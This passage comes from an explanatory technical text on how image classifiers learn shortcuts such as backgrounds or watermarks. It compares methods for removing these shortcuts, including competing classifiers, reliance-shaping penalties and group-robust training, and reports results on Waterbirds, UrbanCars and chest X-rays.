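where a and b are the two heads' answers. If zebras and salmon appear equally often on land and in water, a habitat head and an anatomy head give independent answers and I is 0. Two habitat heads always agree, so I is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit if one head always contradicts the other, which is why Lee and colleagues don't simply reward disagreement. A head that reverses every answer of a habitat head still relies on habitat.

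Someone then labels the 16 pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the developer keeps the head that gets more of them right. On Waterbirds with only matching training pictures, this method had a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for a pair of networks trained separately in the standard way. With four labelled pictures, the method did better than last-layer retraining with 128.

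However, the unlabelled pictures must include many conflict images. If only 2% are conflict images, a habitat head and an anatomy head agree on 98% of the set and I is 0.86 bits, hardly better than for two copies of the habitat rule. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) describes an alternative that needs no second set because it compares how two models respond to small changes in the training pictures. But in Lee and colleagues' own version of that approach, worst-group accuracy was only 33.4%.

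In a well-known story, often told as a warning about shortcuts, a vision system trained to detect tanks in forests learned to detect the weather instead, because the tanks were photographed on sunny days and the empty forests on overcast days. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, who call the story apocryphal, recreated it at the company Aligned AI. They collected pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark ones and trained a CLIP-based classifier on them. It separated the training pictures perfectly but failed on new pictures where the link with brightness was weaker.

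Their program then produced a second classifier that also fitted the training labels. To see how the two differed, they looked at the unlabelled pictures on which the classifiers disagreed most. The two most extreme pictures were enough to show that one classifier relied on brightness and the other on tanks. Nobody had to suggest brightness in advance, although anyone who knew the story would have been looking for it. This is only an illustration, because they showed small sets of pictures and left the algorithm's details for a later paper.

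#### Classifiers that give the same answers

If habitat and anatomy also match in the unlabelled photographs, a habitat classifier and an anatomy classifier give the same answer for every picture the developer has. The developer can't tell them apart by comparing their answers, and has to look inside the classifiers or make new pictures.

Lee and colleagues trained two heads on pictures of a digit beside a vehicle, where both cues always matched the label. They then made heat maps for a training picture that both heads labelled correctly. One head's map marked the digit and the other's marked the vehicle, so a person who knew that the vehicle was the intended cue could choose the right head from that one picture. However, the two cues were in separate halves of the image, whereas water surrounds a salmon. The heads learned different cues because their training also included unlabelled pictures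 in which digits and vehicles did not match.

### Penalising reliance on the background

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) add a rule about what the classifier may rely on. They made a new version of Waterbirds with 2,066 training birds, all on matching backgrounds, and used DINOv2 as the encoder.

To find the direction in which the background changes the encoder's features, they showed it 64 birds, each on both land and water. They subtracted the features for land from those for water, averaged the differences, and scaled the result to length 1 to get the direction v. This step used no labels for the birds. In the simplest version of their method, called reliance shaping, training then minimises

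error on the labels + λ × average of (∇s · v)²

where s is the score for one of the labels and λ sets the strength of the penalty. TCAV only reports ∇s · v, whereas here training pushes it towards zero.

The two-weight network shows why the 64 birds matter. Its inputs are 3h for habitat and a for anatomy, and any weights with 3w_h + w_a = 1 fit the matching photographs perfectly. Showing the same animals on land and in water gives v = (1, 0), and the penalty becomes λ × w_h². The only perfect fit with no penalty is then w_h = 0 and w_a = 1. If the developer instead calculated v from ordinary salmon and zebra photographs, it would point along (3, 1), and the penalty would be λ × (3w_h + w_a)² / 10. This equals λ / 10 for every perfect fit, so it could not favour anatomy.

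When the whole encoder was trainable, standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%, while the different versions of the penalty reached 93% to 97.7%. Each of the four test groups had only 128 pictures, so the best and worst versions differ by about six birds, but the gap from standard training is far too large to be chance. When the encoder stayed fixed, methods that erase the background direction from the features also came close to the result of training on balanced data. When the researchers applied both methods at an intermediate layer of a trainable encoder, the penalties did better than erasure, reaching 85.9% to 93.8%.

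The penalty needs the right direction, and the direction that best detects water is not always the one along which water changes the features. With a fixed encoder, one version of the penalty reached about 90% using the average difference as its direction, but only about 80% using the direction of a linear probe trained to detect the background.

Training can also get around the penalty. When Fel and colleagues kept v fixed, the encoder moved the background information into a new direction that the penalty did not cover, so they recalculated v from the same 64 birds every 100 steps. In other runs, the encoder stopped recording the background or stored it in a form that linear probes couldn't detect. After one erasure method, a linear probe at that layer did little better than chance, but a more flexible probe detected the background almost perfectly. Two layers later, linear probes could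 detect it again. A developer who checked only the original probe would have wrongly concluded that the background was gone.

Penalties can also be conditional. Fel and colleagues trained a classifier for English springer spaniels to use the tongue if it was visible and the ears otherwise, and confirmed the effect by masking parts of the picture. A similar rule might produce the combined zebra and salmon classifier, which uses water only when the body is hidden.

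### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Suppose salmon photographs contain three cues that always match the label: water with a strength of 3, fingers with a strength of 2 and the fish's body with a strength of 1. Gradient descent from zero divides the score in proportion to the squares of the strengths, so water gets 64%, fingers 29% and the body 7%. If the developer stops the network from using water, fingers get 80% and the body 20%. When shown a vet's hand on a zebra that is standing on grass, the original network answers "zebra" because of the grass, while the network that can't use water answers "salmon" because of the hand.

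In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) measured this effect. They made UrbanCars, a set of pictures of city and country cars with two misleading cues: the background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each cue matched the type of car in 95% of the training pictures. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each network lost when one or both cues did not match the type of car.

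| Training method | Cues labelled for training | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group-robust | both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group-robust | background only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group-robust | object only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Last layer retrained | background only | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |

Group-robust training with labels for only one cue nearly removed the loss from that cue but more than doubled the loss from the other. Last-layer retraining had a similar but milder effect. Both methods would have looked successful in a test that changed only the background.

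The same researchers found an unplanned example in ImageNet. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, and adding a similar watermark to the test pictures cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Retraining the last layer on repainted pictures made the network less dependent on texture but increased the watermark's effect on its answers for cartons.

To address this, Li and colleagues train a separate last layer for each kind of edited picture, plus another that estimates which kind of change a new picture contains and weights the other layers' answers accordingly. On UrbanCars this reduced the losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The developer must know how many shortcuts there are and how to edit each one. Later work avoids this requirement by masking everything except the car, and the masking system reached 100% on UrbanCars.

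### What the developer has to supply

| Method | Labelled conflict images | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| Group-robust training | a few | a habitat label for every training photograph |
| Last-layer retraining | a small set | habitat labels, to balance that set |
| Background swapping | none | the animal's rough position in a few hundred photographs |
| Background-invariant pretraining | none | cut-outs of similar animals and many backgrounds |
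| Object masks | none | a way to pick the animal from the objects found |
| Competing classifiers | a few, or a person's choice | many unlabelled conflict images |
| Reliance shaping | none for the penalty | the same animals with and without the unwanted cue |

Published scores can hide some of these requirements, because researchers also use data to choose settings such as the strength of a penalty. One popular method trains a network briefly, treats its mistakes as likely conflict images, and gives them more weight in a second round of training. It needs no habitat labels for the training set, but choosing its settings by worst-group accuracy requires them for the validation images, so someone must already have identified habitat as a cue. Lee and colleagues report that the method scored 86.7% on the worst group of the original Waterbirds when researchers chose settings this way, but 62.5%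 when they used average accuracy. Lee and colleagues' own method fell only from 85.6% to 81.0%.

### When nobody has named the unwanted cue

Using a network's early mistakes to find the cue also works badly when there are several cues. Li and colleagues tried the two-round method on UrbanCars. After one pass through the data, the first network's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time, so the second network learned to avoid the background and rely more on the object. After two passes, the first network's answers followed the object more closely, and the second relied more on the background.

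With swapping and masking, a developer marks where the zebra is and doesn't need to know whether the classifier would otherwise use grass, sky or a safari vehicle. These methods address every cue that lies clearly outside the animal, but not fingers that overlap the fish, stripes that the classifier uses in place of the whole zebra, or traces that the camera leaves across the picture.

Competing classifiers can reveal a cue that nobody suspected, if there are unlabelled images in which the cues conflict and a person can recognise how the classifiers' cues differ. Two heads could both still rely on unwanted cues, such as water and fingers, leaving the developer to choose between two bad classifiers.

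Fel and colleagues tested whether an AI model could name the cue, using chest X-rays of patients with and without a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat the condition with a drain, a tube that shows up on the X-ray. In the 1,152 training images, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the network's activity into 12,288 separate features. They kept the 120 that best separated the two groups and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to score how likely each was to be something other than evidence of disease. Claude picked out drains, heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders.

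Penalising reliance on these features raised worst-group accuracy from 33.3% to at least 56.0%, the accuracy the researchers got by training on balanced data. The test had only 25 patients in each group, so the exact figures are uncertain. The model had no drain labels, but other parts of the experiment depended on them. The researchers calculated the penalised directions from 600 further X-rays, chosen so that drains were equally common with and without the disease, and used drain labels in the validation set to choose the settings. The experiment therefore shows that an AI model can replace the person who names the cue, but not that the method works without images that separate the cue from the disease.
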